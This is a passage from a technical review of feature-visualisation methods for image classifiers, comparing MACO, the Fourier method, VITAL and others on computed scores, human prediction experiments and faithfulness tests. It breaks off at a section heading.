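In the ablation, the average logit is 5.12 for the complete MACO method and 11.7 for the bare version. The parts that make the images more natural therefore reduce the logit by more than half. The trade-off is steeper for the Fourier method, whose transformations reduce its logit by about three quarters.

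The logit and FID have to be read together, because unconstrained noise can produce the highest logits of all, and a method could get a good FID by producing pleasant images that barely excite the unit. The complete MACO recipe has both a higher logit than the complete Fourier method (5.12 against 3.2) and a better FID.

Without transformations, MACO reaches 94 per cent of the Fourier method's logit on FlexiViT, although it can't change any magnitude. In the earlier example of a linear unit with two waves, fixing the magnitudes left the response 59 per cent below the best possible. On FlexiViT, the optimiser evidently finds phases that excite the network nearly as strongly as free magnitudes do, and the resulting images look no more like photographs than the Fourier method's. Excess high-frequency energy is therefore only one way to raise a logit unnaturally, and the constraint doesn't prevent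 the others.

### Two plausibility scores for one model

The plausibility score for the complete method on FlexiViT is 1,473 in the benchmark but 571.68 in the ablation, a 2.6-fold difference. Both use the same name for the measure, and Fel and colleagues don't explain the difference. Fel's thesis reprints both tables without changing the ablation values.

The distance has no natural unit, so a different layer, feature scaling or set of photographs could produce such a gap. The gap doesn't reverse any ranking within a table, but plausibility scores from the two tables can't be combined, and comparing their FIDs also calls for caution.

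### A second comparison on five networks

Görgün and colleagues compared MACO and the Fourier method with their own method, VITAL, which matches a picture's activations to those of photographs. They made three pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and measured how often the visualised network recognised the class (the target accuracy) and how often CLIP did. They also computed the FID.

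They ran MACO at 224 and 1,024 pixels instead of the original 512, and with the Adam optimiser instead of NAdam, but kept the original noise, crop and learning rate. They ran the Fourier method with exactly the same settings, except that its magnitudes were free. The ablation lacked this combination, so this comparison isolates the effect of the magnitude constraint better than the original benchmark does.

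The table shows the results for 224-pixel pictures, in the order MACO / Fourier / VITAL. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Network | Target accuracy | CLIP accuracy | FID, ResNet-50 features | FID, the network's own features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.43 / 21.30 / 99.90 | 12.87 / 6.73 / 66.62 | 361 / 422 / 59 | 361 / 422 / 59 |
| ConvNeXt | 66.07 / 60.07 / 99.97 | 7.20 / 2.77 / 63.53 | 370 / 454 / 89 | 62.6 / 59.6 / 3.9 |
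| DenseNet121 | 9.20 / 15.53 / 99.93 | 9.33 / 4.87 / 58.70 | 419 / 410 / 79 | 1.80 / 1.63 / 0.27 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.33 / 25.30 / 99.80 | 3.93 / 1.67 / 68.17 | 372 / 448 / 128 | 947 / 991 / 126 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.87 / 17.03 / 89.60 | 17.53 / 10.30 / 55.97 | 281 / 332 / 174 | 2,319 / 1,983 / 147 |

With everything else equal, fixing the magnitudes improves scores on most measures. CLIP recognises MACO's images more often than the Fourier method's on all five networks, usually about twice as often. MACO also has higher target accuracy on four of the five. On DenseNet121, the Fourier method's target accuracy is more than six percentage points higher, a difference far too large to be due to chance with 3,000 images.

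Whether MACO has a better FID depends on which network's features are used to compute it. With ResNet-50's features, MACO is better on four of the five networks. With each network's own features, it is better on only two, because the order reverses on ConvNeXt and ViT-L-32. The main results table of Görgün and colleagues uses each network's own features, although their text describes using ResNet-50's. A reader could easily conclude that MACO did worse on ViT-L-32 without noticing that ResNet-50's features give the opposite result.

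The FIDs in the own-feature column cannot be compared across networks, because their range mostly reflects the different sizes of the networks' feature values. For the same reason, they cannot be compared with the 230.68 that Fel and colleagues measured with Inception v3. MACO scores 1.80 on DenseNet121 and 2,319 on ViT-L-32 (lower is better), but when ResNet-50 supplies the features for all five sets, the DenseNet121 pictures are the furthest from photographs and the ViT-L-32 pictures are the closest.

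### Why does the network misread its own pictures?

A target accuracy of 29 per cent is surprisingly low for a method that explicitly raises the class's logit. Görgün and colleagues attribute it to irrelevant features in the pictures that lead the network to misclassify them. In their test, ResNet-50's top two predictions for a MACO picture made for "Maltese dog" were "silky terrier", with a probability of 41 per cent, and "coral reef", with 20 per cent.

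Another possible reason is that the network processes only magnified fragments during optimisation. If the crop size refers to width, the average crop from a 224-pixel picture is 56 pixels wide, and the program enlarges it fourfold before passing it to the network. In the test, the network receives the whole picture, with every motif at about a quarter of the size it had during optimisation. VITAL and DeepInversion, which optimise the whole image and only shift it slightly, both reach about 100 per cent on ResNet-50.

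This would also help explain a conflict between the two studies. Fel and colleagues found that six other networks recognised between 82 and 97 per cent of the MACO pictures made for ResNetV2, while Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet-50 recognised only 29 per cent of its own. The differences between the two residual networks seem too small to account for this gap. Crops from a 512-pixel picture average 128 pixels wide. If a program cuts a 224-pixel window from the picture's centre, the motifs fill much more of the classifier's input than they would if it received the whole picture. Scoring the same pictures at several magnifications would test this explanation.

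Görgün and colleagues found the 1,024-pixel MACO pictures easier to read by eye than the 224-pixel ones, but on ResNet-50 the larger pictures scored worse on every measure. Target accuracy fell from 29.43 to 2.10 per cent, CLIP accuracy fell from 12.87 to 1.60 per cent, and the FID rose from 361 to 495. The comparison did not include 512 pixels, the size MACO's developers chose, so MACO might have scored better or worse at that size.

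### Transformations without fixed magnitudes

Görgün and colleagues' extended results also include Plug-In Inversion, which relies on transformations rather than fixed magnitudes or reference photographs. On ViT-L-32, its pictures reached a target accuracy of 100 per cent and a CLIP accuracy of 38.47 per cent, more than twice MACO's 17.53. Its FID was also better with either set of features. So on this network, an elaborate set of transformations worked better than MACO's constraint and simple crop combined.

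Plug-In Inversion did not work well on every network, however. On ConvNeXt, it again reached 100 per cent target accuracy, but CLIP recognised fewer than 2 per cent of its pictures, compared with 7 per cent for MACO. Perfect target accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a picture is recognisable, since the bell pepper noise would also achieve it.

### Pictures of units inside the network

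Görgün and colleagues tested whether the generated pictures activate neurons inside ResNet-50 as strongly as photographs do. For each of 90 neurons, they compared the pictures with the 50 photographs that activated it most. Their main measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen picture produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen one of these photographs. A value of 0.5 means that neither tends to produce the stronger response.

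VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. A MACO image produced a higher activation than a top photograph only about a quarter of the time, even though the optimiser is designed to maximise activation. The methods ranked in the same order by mean difference in activation.

This is a demanding comparison, because the 50 photographs are the best of more than a million. The change in magnification could also lower the scores of MACO and the Fourier method here, but it can't explain why MACO scores below the Fourier method, since both used the same crops. A more likely cause is that fixing the magnitudes weakens the response of units that respond best to unusual magnitudes, as derived earlier for linear units. FlexiViT's logits don't seem to be weakened this way, but channels in a residual network still might be.

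### Scores on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues also scored the images that EnergyDPS, their diffusion-based method, produced for features of DINOv3. These features have no class names, so target accuracy and CLIP accuracy could not be measured. The team instead used QualiCLIP and NRQM, two programs that rate how good a single image looks without comparing it to an original. Higher scores are better on both.

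They also adjusted every method until its images activated the feature about as strongly as the four best photographs in ImageNet did. This deals with the trade-off between activation and realism more fairly than comparing methods at whatever activation each happens to reach. For 100 random features, the averages were:

| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
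| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |

MACO ranks second on QualiCLIP, while DiffExplainer ranks second on NRQM, well ahead of MACO. EnergyDPS's lead over MACO on QualiCLIP shrinks with depth, from 0.719 against 0.444 in layer 5 to 0.428 against 0.427 in layer 25.

The method in the MACO row may not be MACO. Zhou and colleagues cite the right paper, but they expand the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describe a procedure that optimises pixels directly for 1,000 steps. If their code matches this description, it has no magnitude constraint, and the scores belong to another form of activation maximisation. Until somebody checks the code, these figures are weak evidence about MACO.

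In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the diffusion model behind EnergyDPS with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. Such a model should be badly suited to random DINOv3 features, many of which have nothing to do with faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.579 to 0.479, which they take as a sign that a narrow prior degrades the explanations. But the face model still outscored MACO on both measures, and its NRQM fell only from 6.78 to 6.74, which implies that NRQM mostly measures photographic finish.

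Images that activate a unit strongly tend to score worse on realism, even when a good diffusion model generates them. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues used KID, a relative of FID, to measure how far the generated images were from the model's unguided ones. The distance rose from 30 at an average activation of 6 to 65 at an average activation of 16.

### A photograph would win

Likeness to photographs can't be evidence that a picture explains the network that produced it, because a program that ignored the network could score well too. If the program returned a random photograph of the requested class, its plausibility distance would be small, a set of 500 such photographs would have a low FID, and most classifiers would recognise them. The program would probably beat every method in the benchmark of Fel and colleagues.

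Fel and colleagues excluded methods with learned priors from their benchmark because a prior that pushes pictures towards natural images will inevitably improve the FID. The same objection applies to MACO in a weaker form, because its magnitudes are averages over ImageNet, which also supplies the FID's reference photographs, while the Fourier method gets no such help. But the ablation limits how serious this circularity can be, since the bare version of MACO uses ImageNet's average magnitudes and still scores no better than the bare Fourier method.

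The problem is more serious for VITAL, because its loss rewards pictures for producing the activations that photographs produce, and FID measures how closely a set of pictures matches photographs in activations. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is aligned with their objective. VITAL's pictures for ViT-L-16 also have a far better FID than MACO's when FID is computed from ResNet-50's features, so the gain isn't confined to the network that VITAL matched. The pictures do resemble photographs more, but part of that resemblance comes from the reference photographs.

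CLIP accuracy is less circular, because none of these methods optimised it. But CLIP recognised a higher share of VITAL's pictures for ViT-L-16 (68.17 per cent) than of the real photographs used for comparison (64.78 per cent). The measure tests only whether CLIP can name the class, and a clean, typical example is easier to name than an ordinary photograph.

Transfer to other classifiers has the opposite weakness, because it can give a low score to an image that correctly shows what a network responds to. For example, the "padlock" output of the robust ResNet-50 discussed earlier responded to a pattern of wood. A picture of bare wood explains something important about that network, but other classifiers would be right not to call it a padlock. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture revealing a spurious feature may have to depart from the natural spectrum and would then score lower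 on their measures.

Even for a single method, the best setting depends on the score used. When Görgün and colleagues increased VITAL's reference photographs for ResNet-50 from five to fifty per class, FID worsened from 40 to 59, but CLIP accuracy rose from 58 to 67 per cent. Target accuracy stayed above 99 per cent throughout, even when they added twenty photographs of other classes to the references, which cut CLIP accuracy to 47 per cent. Someone tuning VITAL by FID would therefore choose five photographs rather than the fifty that gave higher CLIP accuracy, and someone relying on target accuracy would hardly notice that a large part of the reference set was wrong.

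## Whether the images help people predict the network

Compared with the computed measures, experiments with people can test more directly whether a visualisation explains anything about the network. In a prediction test, a participant sees visualisations of one unit (the reference images) and then says which of two new images (the queries) excites that unit more. Running both queries through the network gives the right answer, so nobody has to judge whether the visualisation looks good.

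Pure guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent, but people can often do better than that without any references, for example by assuming that a unit responds to animals and not to sky. What matters is therefore the improvement over people who saw no references. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines this as the utility of an explanation:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

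### Choosing between two photographs

Earlier studies of this kind had asked people about a network's final decisions. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to ask about units inside the network. For each GoogLeNet channel tested, the screen showed reference images that excite the channel strongly on one side, reference images that excite it least on the other, and two photographs in the middle, one from each end of the channel's activation range. Participants picked the photograph they thought would excite the channel, stated how confident they were, and then learned the right answer. The reference images were made with the Fourier method in some trials and were ImageNet photographs in others, and some trials had no reference images.

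In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82±4 per cent of trials with the Fourier method's pictures, 92±2 per cent with photographs and close to 50 per cent without references (± covers two standard errors). The pictures helped a great deal, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. With photographs, people were also more confident and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

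The researchers checked whether their method had disadvantaged the synthetic pictures. Accuracy was slightly higher with channels that *Feature Visualization* had singled out as easy to interpret, but the difference was not significant. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Showing one reference image instead of nine lowered accuracy to 65±5 per cent for synthetic pictures and 73±4 per cent for photographs.

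However, this task favours photographs. If the references and one of the queries all show a bird on a branch, a participant can pick that query without knowing whether the bird or the branch excites the unit. Optimisation is supposed to separate the two, but this task doesn't require that distinction.

### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph affects a GoogLeNet channel's response. They took a photograph that strongly excites the channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square 90 pixels wide. In one copy the square was where it lowered the response most, and in the other it was where it left the response highest. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more.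 For example, if the channel responds to a bird in the photograph, covering a branch should make little difference.

The experiment involved 323 crowd workers and two experts, who were the study's first authors. It had five conditions, each with 50 workers who answered 18 trials apiece:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine pictures from the Fourier method | 67±4% or 68±4% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
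| Five photographs and four Fourier pictures | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60±3% |

The paper gives the higher figure for the Fourier method in its abstract and the lower one in its results. Either way, the pictures have a utility of only seven or eight points, nearly the same as photographs. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest. The experts also did about equally well with every kind of reference.

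The claimed advantage of optimisation therefore did not appear, even in a test designed to reveal it. But the test was fairly coarse. The square covers about a sixth of a photograph 224 pixels wide, enough to hide a dog's whole head, so participants never had to decide whether a unit responds to the eye or the face. Accuracy did not exceed 67 per cent even with the blurred photographs, which showed people exactly which patch mattered most. This suggests that something other than the quality of the references limited performance.

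### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* extended the 2020 test to nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked 84 random units per network and had 30 people judge each one. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

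With photographs as references, people were about 80 per cent accurate for every network, whatever its size or training data. They were less accurate for ConvNeXt and ViT than for GoogLeNet, although most differences between networks were not significant.

The researchers tested synthetic pictures on seven of the nine networks, and photographs helped people more on all seven. Accuracy with the synthetic pictures tended to fall as the networks' own ImageNet accuracy rose, which fits the complaint that the 2017 recipe works less well on newer networks. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a partial exception, because its pictures helped people much more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, though far less than photographs did.

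Poor settings may explain part of this result. The recipe's usual settings had been chosen for GoogLeNet, so the researchers used a program to set the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit. They did not revisit every other choice in the recipe.

The researchers made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers, because the ordinary method produced nothing coherent and they distrusted the alternative by Ghiasi and colleagues. That alternative adds strong noise during optimisation, which the researchers regarded as a random search for images that excite the unit. When they reduced or removed the noise, the images became unintelligible. This weakens the evidence that ordinary gradient ascent can produce readable images of a transformer's inner units.

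All these accuracies come from an easy version of the test, in which the queries are among the photographs that activate the unit most and least. For two ResNet-50s, one of them trained with CLIP's method, the researchers also drew queries from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses instead of the top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell almost to chance with synthetic pictures. People seem to have learned only about extreme cases from the pictures, and a network in use mostly receives images that are not extreme.

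People were also poor judges of whether a synthetic picture had helped them. Confident answers were right more often than less confident ones for almost all the networks when people saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthetic pictures.

### Uninformative references

Accuracy is hard to compare across networks because participants can sometimes choose correctly by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, the 25,000th out of 50,000. These contain almost no information about what excites the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a ViT with 32-pixel patches. They could still see the weakly exciting references, and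 if all of those showed flowers, for example, the query with flowers was probably wrong.

In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and this ViT 80 per cent. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, putting ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and the ViT about 26. Small differences between networks in the 2023 results therefore mean little. The comparison between photographs and synthetic pictures is less affected, because it uses the same units for both.

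Colin and colleagues then had participants look at the references for a feature and click on the part of a new photograph where they expected it to respond, so there was no wrong option to eliminate. The score compares the click with a heatmap of where the feature actually responds, and 50 is chance. The study covered features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. The analysis included 377 people across this test and a second one, in which participants described the feature in words.

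A ViT trained only to classify images scored 86. Four more general models of about the same size (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) scored between 71 and 80. A model's performance on standard vision tasks did not predict its score. Features that respond in a small, well-defined area were easier to interpret than features that respond across much of the image. DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks, yet people were most confident about their descriptions of its features.

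This result is consistent with the 2023 study's finding that more capable networks don't have clearer units. But it doesn't show how much MACO helps, because every participant saw a MACO picture together with nine photographs and nine heatmaps, and the score measures their combined effect.

### Replacing the participants with a program

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* estimates that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the test.

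*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human participant with a program that uses LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look, based on the activations of a small trained network. The program compares each query with the nine photographs that activate the unit most, and picks the query that is closest to any of them. Its choices were checked against the human answers from the 2023 study. Agreement was highest in the early layers of ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. It was lower in the deeper layers, where units respond to whole objects.

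*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) presents a score that correlates well with the human results. The score also reproduces the 2023 ranking of networks, according to the project's page of interactive figures, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. But that ranking depends on raw accuracies, so the score may have the same problem with baselines that Colin and colleagues later found in the ranking.

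Klindt and colleagues' program measures how clear a unit is when photographs are the references. They chose photographs because people had done worse with synthetic pictures. The program could in principle test MACO's pictures instead, but someone would first have to check that LPIPS compares stylised pictures with photographs the way people do.

### The MACO experiment

Fel and colleagues tested MACO's pictures on their own in September 2023, which none of the studies above did. They used a version of the covering test, recruiting 191 people online and randomly assigning them to four groups. One group saw pictures from the Fourier method, one saw MACO pictures with the transparency mask, one saw MACO pictures without it, and a control group saw no pictures.

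The units were the outputs for 19 ImageNet classes, including "llama", "broccoli" and "computer mouse", in VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. Every participant answered one question for each class and network, 57 in all. Each question showed four reference pictures in a two-by-two grid and two queries, which were copies of one photograph with a square in different places. Participants had to choose the query that the "machine" would favour. Nobody saw the same photograph twice. Participants practised on six trials with feedback and received none after that.

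Fel and colleagues excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance, which on 57 questions means about 21 or fewer correct answers. This left 174 participants. People who score that low have probably misread the instructions, so excluding them is understandable. But it selects participants by the outcome the study measures, and would bias the comparison if most of those excluded came from one group.

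The results are in log-odds. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, its log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 0 at 50 per cent and 0.85 at 70 per cent. Compared with the control group, the log-odds were 0.69 higher with masked MACO pictures and 0.92 higher with unmasked ones. Each difference has a standard error of 0.13, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Both kinds of MACO picture also did significantly better than the Fourier method, by 0.43 and 0.66. The difference between masked and unmasked pictures was not significant, so there is no evidence that the mask helps people.

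The paper's text does not state the control group's accuracy, and the effect in percentage points depends on it. The table shows what the log-odds would mean for two plausible values:

| References | Log-odds above control | Accuracy if control is 60% | Accuracy if control is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 0.26 | 66% | 75% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 75% | 82% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 79% | 85% |

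The value for the Fourier method comes from subtracting MACO's lead over it from MACO's lead over the control group. Fel and colleagues found no significant difference between the Fourier method and no pictures, but their conclusion that it does not help people understand deeper models is too strong. An improvement from 60 to 66 per cent is about what the Fourier method achieved in 2021, when the improvement was significant. The new experiment was probably too small to reliably detect an effect of that size after correcting for multiple comparisons. MACO's advantage over the Fourier method is much better supported.

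The experiment also doesn't show that MACO helps more on deep networks than on shallow ones. Fel and colleagues compared a statistical model in which each kind of picture has the same effect for VGG16, ResNet50 and the ViT with one in which the effect can differ between networks. The two models fitted almost equally well, and the researchers chose the simpler one, so the published effects are averages over the three networks.

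The same choice matters for the finding that the ViT was hardest to interpret. Its log-odds were 0.49 below those of ResNet50 and 0.35 below those of VGG16, while the difference between ResNet50 and VGG16 was just short of significance. The simpler model applies this gap equally to the control group, who had no pictures to interpret. The questions about the ViT may have been harder to guess, so the gap is weak evidence that visualisations of a ViT are less clear.

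### Limits of the MACO experiment

All the units were class outputs, which makes the test easier to pass than one on inner channels. Someone who recognises a llama in the picture can assume that the unit responds to llamas and choose the photograph that shows more of the llama, without knowing which features of a llama activate the unit. Testing another group with only the word "llama" would have shown how much the pictures add to the class name, and that group might have done just as well.

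The study also had no group that saw photographs as references. Photographs had helped people more than the Fourier method in 2020 and 2023, and about as much in the 2021 covering test. MACO helped more than the Fourier method in this study, but it could still help less than nine photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge the earlier findings and attribute them to unrealistic pictures that people had to use in isolation. They recommend showing visualisations together with other explanations, as their LENS website does.

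They also changed how they placed the squares. In a pilot with 42 people, they followed the 2021 rule, which puts one square where the response falls most and the other where it stays highest. For class outputs, the second square often landed on the background, and the control group answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly without any pictures. This left little room for improvement, since an effect of 0.69 would have raised the score only to 91 per cent.

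In the main study, the second square therefore covered either an object of another class in the same photograph or a different part of the same object. This was a sensible change, but it mixed two kinds of question. If the squares cover a llama and a dog, a participant only has to know which animal the unit responds to. If one square covers the llama's head and the other its legs, the participant has to know which part affects the network more. Only the second kind of question tests something that the class name wouldn't reveal, and the published analysis doesn't separate the two.

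### Rating and naming in the VITAL study

The study of VITAL, the method that matches activations to those of photographs, relied mainly on other tasks. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to do three things:

- rate from 1 to 5 how well a class picture fits a given word, for ten random classes
- rate on the same scale how well a picture of an inner neuron fits the photograph crops that excite it most
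- describe a class picture in a word or a short phrase, without being told the class

VITAL did best on all three tasks. In both rating tasks, it received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. For the descriptions, a language model measured how close each answer was in meaning to the true class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. At the fifth percentile, its similarity was still nearly 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

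These tasks all measure whether a picture is recognisable, not whether it helps a participant predict what the network will do. They therefore share a weakness with the computed scores, because an accurate picture of a mistake in the network, such as the wood pattern for "padlock", would score poorly.

The ratings of inner neurons are also partly circular. VITAL builds its picture of a neuron from photograph patches that strongly activate it, and participants compared that picture with crops chosen in much the same way. A method that copied one of the crops would probably have scored highest. MACO, the only competitor in this task, doesn't use such patches.

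Görgün and colleagues ran a second study with MACO's protocol, in which people choose between two options, and VITAL again did best. This is better evidence than the ratings, because each question has a right answer that depends on the network. But if the units were class outputs, as in the original experiment, a picture that makes the class easy to recognise would again be enough for people to answer correctly.

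## Whether the images are faithful to the network

A visualisation can help people predict a network's choices without faithfully showing what makes a unit respond to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues examined the faithfulness of ordinary feature visualisations by comparing how a network processes them with how it processes photographs. They also worked out mathematically how much one can infer about a unit's response to other images from the image that activates it most.

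### Do visualisations and photographs activate the same units?

If a picture made for the "cat" output shows what the network detects in cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before that output as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, using class outputs because we know what those are supposed to detect. They picked ten classes at random and made ten pictures for each with the Fourier method. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, excluding any the network misclassified.

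For each pair of images, they computed Spearman's rank correlation in every layer. This ranks a layer's activations by size for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. Let $S$ be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, $D$ the average for photographs of different classes, and $V$ the average for a photograph and a visualisation of the same class. The score for a layer is

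$$\frac{V-D}{S-D}$$

The score is 1 if visualisations resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if $S$ were 0.30, $D$ 0.20 and $V$ 0.21, the score would be 0.1.

The similarity score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where cat photographs had about as little in common with cat visualisations as with pizza photographs. The score rose in the last third, but this is weak evidence of similar processing, because the optimiser raises the class output directly and the layers just before it have to change accordingly. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

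A reviewer suggested that the visualisations might fail because they were unlike anything in the training data. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues computed new baselines from two other collections of photographs, one of which, NINCO, contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same NINCO class still produced much more similar activations than an ImageNet photograph and a visualisation did. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the failure, although the visualisations may differ from the training data far more than any NINCO photograph does.

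They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This is probably too strong, because the correlation covers every channel at every position, which in the network's largest layer means 802,816 activations (64 channels on a 112 by 112 grid). If a photograph shows a dog's head in the middle and a visualisation shows heads in the corners, the same channels may respond in different places, and the correlation will be low. The correlation also gives equal weight to activations that don't affect the class output. For example, cat photographs often share sofas and carpets, which a good visualisation of the cat output should leave out. Averaging each channel over its positions and weighting it by its effect on the output would show how much of the gap remains.

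A picture can also pass the check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network trained on photographs that always showed cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass easily, although the unit ignores the cow.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied a similar check to images that start as photographs. Its method takes a photograph $x_0$ and looks for the image $x$ that maximises

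$$L(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\|f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\|$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation and $f_\ell$ gives the activations in layer $\ell$. The penalty discourages changes that would make an early layer respond very differently from how it responded to the photograph. The experiment modified 1,751 photographs from 50 classes to raise their class outputs in Inception-V1. Averaged over the layers, the modified images correlated better with other photographs of their class than those photographs did with each other, while conventional visualisations again did poorly. Without the penalty, the modified images drifted towards the conventional result.

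These images had a large advantage, since each began as a photograph of the right class and the penalty directly rewarded natural activations. But the result shows that an optimiser can raise a class output while the network still processes the image as it usually processes that class.

It is uncertain how MACO would do on the test by Geirhos and colleagues, who applied it only to the Fourier method. The closest measure in the MACO benchmark is the plausibility score, which also uses activations from intermediate layers. By that measure, MACO's images were 19 to 40 per cent closer to photographs than the Fourier method's. But the score covers only the distance to photographs of the intended class, so it can't show whether the network processes MACO's image of a cat more like photographs of cats than photographs of pizzas.

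### What the best image implies about other images

Even a perfect optimiser finds only the image that produces a unit's strongest response. Geirhos and colleagues asked what someone could infer from that image about the unit's response to any other image. They generously assumed that the person knows the images with the highest and lowest responses, and the exact response to each.

Here is an example with images of only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. Compare two units:

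$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2, \qquad f'(x) = 0.9 + 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2$$

Both $f$ and $f'$ respond most strongly to the image (1, 0), with a value of 1, and most weakly to (0, 1), with a value of 0. Their visualisations are therefore identical. But when both pixels are white, $f$ responds with 0.9 and $f'$ with 0.1. Anyone who predicts this response from the visualisation alone must be wrong by at least 0.4 for at least one of them.

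The general theorem says that for every unit $f$, and every rule $D$ for turning the visualisation $\Phi$ into predictions, there is another unit $f'$ with the same visualisation for which

$$\max_x\,|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)| \ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

A person could guarantee an error no larger than this without looking at the pictures, just by always guessing halfway between the highest and the lowest response. The answer depends on what else one knows about the unit:

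| Known about the unit | Can one predict its response? | Can one tell whether the response is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It is linear in pieces, like a ReLU network | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
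| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no rule works for every unit of that kind, though some predictions may still succeed. People did better than chance in the prediction tests because, according to Geirhos and colleagues, the participants' assumptions happened to suit the units tested. Ordinary training may well favour such units, but this is an open question. The theorem therefore rules out guaranteed predictions, but a visualisation may still be a useful clue.

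It also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the gradient turned during the first steps of optimisation for 84 Inception-V1 units. People found units whose gradient turned less somewhat easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability. A second measure, based on the whole optimisation path, showed no relation to interpretability, and Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as very preliminary.

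The theorem also applies to MACO. MACO searches only images with the prescribed magnitudes, so it can't distinguish two units that agree on those images and differ on all others. The same kind of argument applies to dataset examples, because two units can share their top five photographs and respond differently to a sixth. People can also alter a network to make its visualisations misleading, and fixing the magnitudes doesn't guarantee protection against this.

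### What different limits reveal about a linear unit

Visualisation fails in the two-pixel example because each pixel has to stay between 0 and 1. The best image lies at a corner of the allowed range and depends only on the sign of each weight. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could help. With a norm constraint and no limit on individual pixels, the best image is proportional to the weights, so $f$ gives (0.9, −0.1) and $f'$ gives (0.1, −0.9), each scaled to the chosen norm.

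A magnitude constraint loses some of this information again. For a linear unit, MACO brings every wave into phase with the unit's weight for that wave, and leaves the magnitudes as they were. The picture reveals the phases of the weights but nothing about their sizes. Suppose natural photographs have magnitudes of 10 and 1 at a low and a high frequency, as in the earlier example:

| Weights (low, high) | Picture under a norm constraint | Picture under MACO | Response to the MACO picture |
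|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (3.18, 9.53) | (10, 1) | 13 |
| (3, 1) | (9.53, 3.18) | (10, 1) | 31 |

When one unit gives the high frequency three times as much weight as the low one and another unit does the reverse, MACO still produces the same picture for both if their weights have the same phases, and only the units' responses differ.

However, the norm-constrained picture isn't clearly more faithful. For the first unit, 90 per cent of the picture's energy is in the high frequency, but that frequency supplies only 3 of the 13 units of response to an average photograph with both waves in phase. The norm-constrained picture shows what the unit is most sensitive to, while MACO shows the waves in the proportions found in an average photograph, which is an advantage for a network that people use on photographs. MACO keeps out patterns like the bell pepper noise without a trained generator that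 could add objects of its own.

Zhou and colleagues argue that every regulariser acts as a hidden prior, so the image depends on the regulariser as well as on what activates the unit. MACO's prior gives equal weight to every image with the average Fourier magnitudes and excludes all others, including nearly all photographs.

### A grating detector

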